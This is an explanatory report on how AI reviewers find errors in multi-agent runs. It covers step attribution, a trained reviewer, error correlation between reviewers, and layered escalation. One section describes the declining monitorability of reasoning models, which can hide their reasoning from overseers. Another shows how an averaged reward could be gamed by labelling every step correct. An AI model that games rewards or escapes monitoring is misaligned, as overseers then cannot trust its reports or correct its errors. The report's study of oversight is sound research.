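When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four kinds and none of the 100 clean runs. When the model saw every step but was asked only about the reply, the difference between the shares of faulty and clean runs it flagged was 0.69 instead of 1.00, so the instruction mattered as well as the evidence. A scripted support desk with one clear fault per run is much easier to review than the runs in TRAVERSE, where models struggled even when told to go step by step.

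Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025), in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, changed the presentation for runs with several agents. Their method, ECHO, is a form of hierarchical error attribution, where "hierarchical" refers to the amount of detail around each step and not to the ranks of the agents. For any step under examination, the reviewer gets:

- the full text of that step and its immediate neighbours
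- the main reasoning from steps two or three places away
- short summaries of outcomes from steps four to six places away
- only the milestones from the rest of the run

The aim is to show a decision in detail, along with any early assumption it depends on. Simple text patterns select the material, which takes little compute but can miss an important line with none of the expected keywords. In the purchasing system, the planner's note might look too routine to count as a milestone.

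Three reviewers then examine the run separately. ECHO draws them from six roles, such as a conservative one that requires strong evidence and a skeptical one that questions assumptions. All three use Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each names an agent and a step and gives a confidence score. The system then takes a vote weighted by confidence, excluding any answer that scores below 0.3.

ECHO was tested on Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs that supplied most of the 95 runs Wang and colleagues examined. It identified the agent at fault in 67% to 69% of cases and the exact step where the error occurred in 27% to 29%. The table compares ECHO with simpler methods on the hand-built part of the collection, where the reviewers also had the correct answer to the task.

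| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole run at once | 57.7% | 6.0% | 35.0% | 42.8% |
| Go through it step by step | 36.0% | 6.6% | 20.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeatedly choose the half with the error | 51.7% | 6.9% | 22.4% | 36.2% |
| ECHO | 68.4% | 28.1% | 42.1% | 61.4% |

ECHO's biggest advantage is naming the exact step where a run went wrong. A reviewer that read the whole run at once came within three steps of the error nearly as often, and used about a third as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Hiding the correct answer lowered ECHO's accuracy by only one or two points, which matters because a company that already knew the answer would have less need for a reviewer. The models are old and this part of the collection is small, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages.

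*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger benchmark, supports the same conclusion. It contains 1,140 failed runs in which people had marked the agent responsible and the earliest decisive step. Half of the runs continued for 48 steps or more after that step. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the reviewer, the best of five existing methods identified the exact step in 13.2% of runs. A new method that organised the original records and the instructions passed between agents raised this to 24.1% without extra training, and identified the right role in 51.1%. Organising the evidence better clearly helps, but the reviewer still got the step wrong in about three runs in four.

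### Training a small reviewer

Rahman and colleagues instead trained a reviewer, Scout, on 1,904 labelled runs of software repair and computer use. Scout has 4 billion parameters and is built on a Qwen reasoning model.

The labels recorded which steps were wrong but not why, so the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash each run and its labels and had it write an explanation for every step. They kept an explanation only if its verdicts matched the labels exactly. They first trained Scout to imitate these explanations. Scout then wrote four analyses of its own for each run, and a reward based on the labels made it more likely to write analyses like the better ones.

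For a run that contains mistakes, the main part of the reward is

R_step = R_c × R_i

where R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Taking the average of the two would have been simpler, but a model could exploit it. Consider a run of 20 steps, 2 of them wrong.

| What the reviewer does | R_c | R_i | Average | Product |
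|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every step correct | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Labels every step incorrect | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Finds one mistake, wrongly flags two steps | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Finds both mistakes, wrongly flags two steps | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Averaging the two scores gives half marks to a reviewer that labels every step as correct without reading any of them. Multiplying them gives zero to a reviewer that labels every step as correct or every step as wrong, so the reviewer has to find mistakes and also leave sound steps alone.

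Early in training, all four analyses may fail to find a real mistake. The product is then zero for each of them, so training has no better analysis to reinforce. The full reward is therefore 0.7 × R_step plus 0.3 for a correct verdict on the whole run. For a run without mistakes, R_step is 1 if Scout labels every step as correct and 0 otherwise.

Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger general models did, both on runs held back from training and on biology runs, though its training included none from that field. Some of its advantage probably comes from learning what these annotators counted as a mistake. That helps if a company wants a reviewer to apply the company's own standard, but Shen and colleagues' measurements suggest that matching such labels isn't the same as finding the step that made a run fail.

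The researchers also tested Scout on a task that does not depend on the labels. Agents had already made about five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scout estimated the probability that each attempt was correct, and the system submitted the one with the highest estimate. The success rate rose from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, which amounts to about seven more tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made the estimates instead, the rate was 84.3%. With Gemini 3.0 Flash, it was 80.9%, slightly worse than a single attempt.

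The gains were smaller outside command-line tasks. On 500 software repairs, success rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, and another agent in the comparison reached 76.8% in a single attempt. In biology, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. Most of Scout's training runs came from command-line tasks, which may explain the difference.

Choosing among finished runs is easier than the reviewing that the purchasing system needs. Scout only has to rank attempts at the same task, so it doesn't matter if all of its estimates are too high. It also doesn't repair anything, so if the planner misread the price list in all five attempts, Scout could only choose among wrong recommendations. The method requires several complete attempts before anything takes effect, which suits code in a test environment better than orders and emails.

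### How much of the reasoning a reviewer can see

The models in TRAVERSE could read the reasons an agent wrote down, except in runs from one harness that does not record them. Future reviewers may have less to read. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

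UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute's main worry is agents that exceed their instructions, but the primer also lists mistakes among the things that monitoring should reveal. A loss of monitorability also affects reviews of honest errors.

Developers report the trend too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as showing "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. (Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts.) Google DeepMind has called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, although it says the model's written reasoning is still legible and informative.

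*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate that, without any written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. AISI's estimate, from mathematics alone, was 30 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that models would not reach 30 minutes until the end of the decade. Converting a price per box into a price per bulb is well within what a model can do without written reasoning, so a planner could get it wrong without writing down any intermediate steps.

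Some of an agent's reasoning never reaches the reviewer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Google's API returns a signed code in place of the text. Anthropic has a setting that returns the reasoning in full. If a company's agents and reviewers come from different developers, the reviewer may therefore see only a summary. Even complete reasoning is imperfect evidence, because what a model writes does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

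Losing this text would probably hurt a reviewer's ability to find where a run went wrong more than its ability to tell that it did. In four runs that Shen and colleagues read closely, the GPT-6 judges tended to mark the step where the agent stated its wrong diagnosis in full, while the older judges marked the action that followed. If the agent never states the diagnosis, that action is the first visible sign of it. In 35 of their 47 failed runs, the largest loss came at or before the agent's first edit, when the agent was still reading files and a reviewer had little besides this text to judge. The planner's note about the light bulbs is easier to judge because a reviewer with the price list doesn't need the planner's reasoning.

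## When does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

A single reviewer misses many errors, so a developer might add a second reviewer, which helps only if it catches errors the first one missed. If both run on the same model and read the same text, they may miss the same errors, in which case the second review costs money but catches little that the first didn't.

### The chance that both reviewers miss an error

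If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss a given error is 9% (0.3 × 0.3). In practice, their misses are usually related, because an error that is hard for one model to detect is often hard for another.

For a given error, let X be 1 if the first reviewer misses it and 0 if it catches it, and let Y be the same for the second reviewer. X × Y is 1 only when both miss the error, so the chance of a joint miss is the average of X × Y. That average equals the average of X times the average of Y, plus the covariance of X and Y. If both reviewers have the same miss rate m, the first part is m². The covariance is the correlation r times the two standard deviations, each of which is √(m(1 − m)). This gives

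chance that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

Dividing by m gives the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses. The second reviewer therefore catches a share (1 − m)(1 − r) of what the first one missed. For a miss rate of 30%, the results are:

| Correlation r | Both miss the error | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% | 70% |
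| 0.25 | 14% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 30% | 0% |

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a general formula for the probability that two reviewers with miss rates p and q both miss an error, pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)), where r is the correlation between their misses. If the miss rates are 10% and 5% and the misses are independent, both reviewers miss 0.5% of errors. If the better reviewer misses only errors that the other also misses, both miss 5%, ten times as many, although their individual miss rates haven't changed.

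Adding a second reviewer also increases false alarms if the system acts on a flag from either one. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged about 55% of sound software runs in the TRAVERSE benchmark. Two independent reviewers with that false-alarm rate would flag about 80% of sound runs. Independence helps a pair catch more errors, but it also makes them wrongly flag more runs.

### Separately written programs that failed together

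Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the other 21 were right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were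 independent.

Programs from different universities shared failures, and about half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places.

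Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the work, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless, and it noted that the result came from a single application.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

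Using a different coding tool did not reliably prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 65% from the same tool failed exactly the same tests, compared with 55% from different tools.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than half of the single programs' failures came from one program, which the other two members of a group could outvote. The worst groups failed 419 tests, apparently because two of their three programs made the same circle mistake.

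### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

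Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a reviewer from another company may therefore differ less from the first model than a developer expects. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others, and found that a grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

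In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report much less overlap. They gave models a long research report or the record of a coding run and asked whether the work met one specific requirement. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding runs.

These results can both be true because they measure different things. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 100 wrong. They are both wrong on 30 questions, and on 18 of those they give the same wrong answer.

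| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong, as in Kim and colleagues | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Shared errors as a share of all questions that either model gets wrong | 30 of 170 | 18% |
| Correlation r | (0.03 − 0.01)/0.09 | 0.22 |

The rate at which two reviewers agree when both are wrong doesn't show how often both are wrong, which is what matters most for a pair of reviewers. The measure also can't be used for yes-or-no verdicts, because two reviewers that are both wrong about an item must have given the same answer.

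Low overlap does not show that errors are independent. Peng and colleagues conclude that the judges' failures have more to do with each model's tendencies than with how hard the requirements are. But the three judges had error rates of only about 5% to 15%. If overlap is defined as in the table, independent errors would overlap by about 4% on research reports and 7% on coding runs. The actual overlap was roughly three to four times that, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 to 0.25. This is still fairly encouraging, because a second judge would then disagree with about two-thirds of the first one's errors.

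Correlated errors also limit how much a larger panel can help. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation (r) of 0.39. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges as k/(1 + (k − 1)r), which is about 2.2 for these nine. Adding judges whose errors are equally correlated could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

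When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three datasets that Kohli used. However, an answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagree about such sentences, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings.

### A reviewer from another model family

Developers often choose a reviewer from a different model family, hoping it will miss different errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. They read each model's verdicts on a set of claims with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, and counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim.

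With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

The two-reviewer formula helps explain why the lower correlation made so little difference. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both miss an error from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but lowering each reviewer's miss rate to 10% reduces it to 4.2%. A more accurate reviewer can therefore be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the first reviewer's. Joint errors also varied from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, so it makes sense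 to test the specific pair instead of relying on model family.

Testing whether two models share errors normally requires known right answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute, in which both models judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

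Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a clearer benefit from using a checker from another model family. They tested 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks. The models checked their own solutions, solutions from others in their family, and solutions from other families. They define "verifier gain" for a setup where the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. It is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the solver's accuracy without a checker.

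Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers. If the checker also accepts 60% of the wrong answers, about 69% of accepted answers are right, for a gain of 9 points. If it accepts only 30% of the wrong answers, the gain is 22 points.

Checking helped least when models checked their own solutions and most when they checked solutions from another model family. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Checking helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual recall, where a checker needs the same knowledge as the solver.

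Reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they had already checked them while solving the problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, and DeepSeek models in 73%. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models used them in only 1% to 2%.

Reviewers from other model families may look better partly because of how the researchers calculated the gain. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, so a strong model can raise its own score only slightly but can raise the scores of weaker models in other families by more. This limit does not explain why stronger models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family. One possible reason is that the few errors a strong model still makes are the most convincing ones.

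The two studies also examined different relationships. Lu and colleagues studied similarity between a reviewer and the author of the work, while Gorbett and colleagues studied similarity between two reviewers when neither wrote the claims. Both relationships matter in a system of agents, because two reviewers that run on the same model as the planner may share blind spots with each other and may also accept the planner's reasoning too readily.

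### One model in every role

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a system loses by relying on one model. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers combined the solutions by majority vote and compared the improvement with what would have been possible if the models had failed independently.

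In a study of code writing, voting among five solutions raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement possible if the solutions had failed independently, and that share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the solutions. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt. Giving one model several roles, such as planner and skeptical reviewer, may therefore add less variety than the role names suggest, although the study did not test code review.

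### Two reviews of the same 150 errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) directly compares a second review by the same model with one by a different model. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted five errors in each. Opus 4.6 and three models from other developers then reviewed this work in 900 sessions under ten sets of conditions.

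| Reviews | Errors found, of 150 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One by the same model | 56 | 37.3% |
| Two by the same model | 64 | 42.7% |
| One by the same model and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 | 56.7% |

The first review missed 94 errors. A second review by the same model found 8 of them, while GPT-5.4 found 29. Both models missed the other 65, more than the roughly 54 expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31.

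A new session alone made no significant difference when a model reviewed its own work. Its F1 score was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the work. A repeated review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the review in a new session.

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. On its own it found 64 errors, as many as the two same-model reviews combined. On the 29 pieces of work Song could compare, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, had a lower F1 score than the same-model reviewer. The best reviewer may also depend on the type of work, since the same-model reviewer did better on code and the other models did better on tutorials.

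Song reports serious problems with the records behind these results. The same-model reviews survive only as transcribed files, without the model's original output. In one run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Song excluded that run and calls the other same-model records unverified.

A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The keywords came from Korean text, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have failed to count some of the errors they found. This would make the second model look more useful than it was.

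The size of the advantage also depends on which runs are compared. Pairs of same-model reviews found 30.0% to 42.7% of the errors and mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7%, so every mixed pair did better than every same-model pair. The headline figures, however, are the highest in each range.

### Different evidence instead of another opinion

Reviewers can miss the same errors because they read the same material, even if their judgements are independent. Suppose 20% of errors leave no trace in the text that both reviewers read, and each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each then misses 30% of all errors (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), and both miss 21% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125²). The correlation between their misses is 0.58, and using a different model for either reviewer could not bring the joint misses below 20%.

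The second reviewer could be replaced with a program that compares the agents' notes with the source documents. If the first reviewer misses 30% of errors and the program misses half, together they miss 15% (0.3 × 0.5), provided that their misses are unrelated. A fairly crude check with its own evidence can therefore add more than a second careful reader of the same text. In the purchasing system, such a check would have to open the supplier's price list. Useful evidence is often available, as it was in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

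Software tests can provide this kind of evidence, as can checks of the environment, such as searching a database to see whether a booking exists. Their results don't depend on whether a model finds the work convincing, but they cover only what someone thought to check. All the faulty programs in the missile experiment and in its repetition with coding agents had passed 200 tests. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. An agent that writes its own tests can also build its misunderstanding into them.

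Another option is to check agents' work with fixed rules instead of a language model. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a program that checks each handover between agents against a contract, a set of rules for what the workflow allows. In one example, the contract allows a 10% discount and an agent offers 40%, so the program blocks the handover before another agent can issue the invoice.

Elina, who works for Maat's developer, tested it in 522 trials of six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage. The agents all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the trials included planted errors in data that the agents would normally trust. Maat halted 94 runs, and Elina read through all of them:

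| Reason for the halt | Runs |
|---|---|
| A planted error | 45 |
| A real defect that nobody had planted | 13 |
| An agent that rightly reported it could not decide | 1 |
| A false alarm | 35 |

The false alarms came from faults in Maat itself. In eight cases it treated a legitimately empty answer, such as a patient with no declared allergies, as missing information. In four others it compared correct refusals to pay an insurance claim with the amount due on a valid claim.

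The first version of the paper reported improvements in all six workflows, partly because some scoring programs counted any early halt as a success. Elina has withdrawn that claim. Among runs that finished or stopped for a real defect, Maat clearly improved results in five workflows and made almost no difference in the sixth. If false alarms count as failed work, Maat made results worse in four workflows.

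A fixed rule does not share a language model's blind spots, but it can have its author's, and it repeats the same mistake every time. A contract could catch the wrong price for the light bulbs by requiring the number of bulbs in each package, copied from the supplier's page, but only if the contract's author anticipated that some suppliers sell bulbs by the box.

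## How should reviewers be arranged across the layers?

Every agent in a system is another place where an error can start. Suppose an orchestrator divides a task among ten workers, and each worker divides its part among ten more, for a total of 111 agents. If each agent makes an error 1% of the time and any one error spoils the result, the task fails about 67% of the time (1 − 0.99^111). A developer has to decide where to put reviewers, what each one reads, and whose decision counts when they disagree.

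### Voting at every position

A simple arrangement is to have three agents do each piece of work and take the majority answer. If each agent is wrong with probability p and their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that all three are wrong is p³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

With three agents at each position, an error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%, and a rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%. Across all 111 positions, this lowers the chance of failure from 67% to about 3% but triples the work.

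Voting raises the error rate on questions that agents usually get wrong, for example from 70% to 78%. It also does little about correlated errors, since three copies of the planner that all misread the same price list would vote for the wrong price.

A majority vote also requires agents to give the same answer, which they rarely do when a task has many good solutions. Three agents asked for a plan will probably write three different ones. They can instead vote on which plans to approve, but this reduces errors only if they recognise bad plans more often than chance.

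On long tasks, the agents also need a shared plan that any of them could continue from. If they choose one agent's first step and only that agent knows the plan behind it, the other two can't judge the second step or take over if the first agent fails. In the purchasing system, the shared notes would serve as that plan, so an error in them would affect all three voters.

### How many errors an orchestrator catches

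Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, using nine models that are now at least a year old, and gave single agents and teams the same total computing budget. The teams were:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
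- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results over several rounds.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with each other as peers.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also talk to each other.

The best-known result is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed on about 53% of tasks, so no team could have failed even twice as often as they did.

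The 17.2 is a "trace-level" figure, an estimate based on the tokens in run records of how much extra work comes from coordination failures between agents. It is hard to interpret because the agents in independent teams never communicated and, by the researchers' count, had no coordination failures. The measure also had no significant overall relationship with success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

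The same study has two other measures that are easier to understand, which compare a team's factual errors and its failed tasks with those of a single agent. I is the figure for independent teams, and C is the figure for coordinated teams.

| Measure, where a single agent is 1 | I | C | Share of errors caught, 1 − C/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-level amplification | 17.2 | 4.4 | 74% |
| Factual errors | 1.046 | 0.773 | 26% |
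| Failed tasks | 1.18 | 1.01 | 15% |

The last column shows the share of an independent team's errors that reviewers would have to catch to explain the difference. The coordinated figure for factual errors is an average over centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams. The other two coordinated figures are for centralised teams, and the figures for failed tasks come from average success rates. Independent teams made only 4.6% more factual errors than single agents. A developer who relied on the trace-level figure would expect an orchestrator to catch about three-quarters of errors, but the other measures suggest a share closer to a quarter or less.

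*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for results like these. It compares the wiring of agent systems and gene networks, and proves a theorem on error amplification whose qualitative predictions are consistent with published benchmarks. Wiring can plausibly explain why teams do worse when nobody checks their work, but it can't easily explain a factor of 17.2. If any single error spoils the result, a team of n agents goes wrong at most n times as often as one agent with the same error rate. A factor of 17.2 would therefore need at least 18 agents, and the main experiments used at most four. The figures for factual errors and failed tasks are well within the limit of a factor of four.

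Some kinds of error were easier for an orchestrator to catch than others:

| Kind of error | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Numerical errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Missing context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Coordination failures | none | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

Centralised teams did best on missing context, probably because an orchestrator that combines several results can detect what one worker left out. They improved least on numerical errors, which include unit conversion mistakes. The planner's confusion between a box and a bulb is a similar mistake. Hybrid teams had more ways to communicate but did worse on numerical errors (26.4%) and coordination failures (12.4%).

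### Tasks that a single agent does better

On two of the six benchmarks, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The table compares success rates on those two benchmarks with those on financial analysis, where teams helped most.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 34.6% |
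| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 51.1% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% | 60.4% |

In one PlanCraft task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the item. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between agents used up the budget. Financial analysis suits a team better because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news.

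The losses in software repair are much smaller and come from only 20 tasks per combination of model and team, so they are weak evidence against teams. Across all six benchmarks, centralised teams succeeded on 46.3% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%, even though coordination reduced factual errors. Centralised teams took about 28 turns on average, compared with 7 for a single agent. When the computing budget is fixed, review leaves less for the work itself. A company that pays for extra computing for review might do better than these figures suggest.

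Kim, Gu and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They describe this as their most robust finding, but their stricter analysis mainly supports a different claim, that systems do better on tasks where single agents do better. It did not clearly establish the effect of adding agents to an already successful one. Office tasks were also an exception to the rule in their data, with single agents succeeding 62.9% of the time and decentralised teams 66.4%. The rule is a reason to test a single agent first, but not to rule out a team.

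### Escalation through three tiers

A hierarchy can save effort by sending only some cases to its upper layers. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built such a system for medical safety, modelled on the way a nurse refers a case to a physician and then a specialist. It works as follows:

1. A recruiter agent reads the case and chooses the kinds of expertise it needs.
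2. A router assigns each expert agent to one of three tiers, with at most three agents in the first, two in the second and one in the third.
3. Agents in the lowest tier assess the risk, give their reasons and a confidence score, and say whether the case should go higher. They can discuss it with each other first.
4. If any agent or the tier as a whole asks for escalation, the next tier can accept the case or send it back with feedback.
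5. A final agent reads all the opinions and discussions and makes the decision.

Agents in every tier read the original case as well as the opinions from below, whereas the checker in the purchasing system could be given only a recommendation. A specialist agent can therefore notice a symptom that the nurse agent left out, if the case reaches that specialist.

The researchers tested the system on five benchmarks on topics such as medical ethics and unsafe requests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role, it gave appropriate answers to 64.6% of a set of difficult medical prompts, compared with 60.6% for the next-best method. On decisions about which patients to treat first, it scored 62.0%, while a single agent playing all three tiers scored 55.1%. Separate agents therefore seem to help even when they run on the same model. With a smaller model, the tiered system cost about six times as much as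 a single direct answer.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues report that the hierarchy absorbed up to 24% of individual agents' errors before they could compound. Even at its best, it let about three-quarters of them through. An escalation system can miss an error at several points. Suppose, as an invented example, that first-tier agents make 100 errors and escalate 40 of those cases, and that the second tier accepts 32 of them and corrects 24. If the second tier corrected every case it accepted, corrections would rise only to 32. If the first tier instead escalated 80 cases, and the second tier accepted and corrected them at the original rates, corrections would rise to 48. A longer chain of overseers has the same problem, because a third or fourth tier can correct only what the tiers below send up.

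In the medical system, requests for human review tended to come from agents with higher confidence, and most of the very confident requests concerned cases that the agents had rated as high or critical risk. This is sensible for cases that look dangerous, but it offers less protection when an agent overlooks a dangerous symptom, because the agent may then rate the case as low risk and not escalate it.

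### When a higher tier overrules a correct answer

Higher tiers also introduced errors. Kim, Jeong and colleagues report that the system absorbed 24% of errors and overruled correct agents less than 8.4% of the time. As in self-review, correct answers are often more common than wrong ones, so even the lower rate can affect many answers.

Suppose the hierarchy corrects 24% of wrong answers and spoils 8.4% of right ones, the upper limits for both rates. If agents are right 60% of the time, it corrects 9.6 answers in every 100 and spoils about 5. If they are right 90% of the time, it corrects 2.4 and spoils about 7.6. The two effects cancel out when agents are right about 74% of the time. The two limits may come from different tests, so 74% is not a measured threshold, but the calculation shows why a developer should measure both rates before adding another tier above a fairly reliable agent.

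The result was more encouraging when six physicians reviewed the system's work on 20 cases about how to prioritise patients. Kim, Jeong and colleagues report that the doctors' feedback raised the system's accuracy from 40% to 60% without turning any correct assessment into a wrong one. That would be 12 correct decisions instead of 8. If each of those four changes had been equally likely to help or harm, all four would have helped about 6% of the time, so the evidence is promising but limited.

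The physicians agreed moderately well on whether a case needed human oversight, with an agreement score of 0.61. They agreed much less on whether the system's recommendation was appropriate (0.26) and not at all on whether it had dealt with the main safety risks (−0.10). Adding a human at the top doesn't guarantee a clear right answer, and a different physician might have overruled the system in different cases.

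### Which layer needs the strongest model?

Kim, Jeong and colleagues removed agents from one tier at a time and measured the effect on safety. Safety fell most when they removed the first tier and least when they removed the third. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes the lower tiers as indispensable on this basis. But the first tier had three agents and the third had one, so removing the first tier took away more review. Agents in the first tier also review cases that never reach the third. The result shows that the first tier contributed a lot to safety, but it doesn't show that an agent there is worth more than an agent higher up.

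A second experiment is more useful for deciding which tier to spend money on. The researchers put the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above, then reversed the order. The system was safer with the strongest models first, and nearly as safe as one that used the strongest model everywhere. A strong model in the first tier can avoid errors and recognise cases that need escalation. If a weaker model there misses those cases, a strong model in the third tier may never see them.

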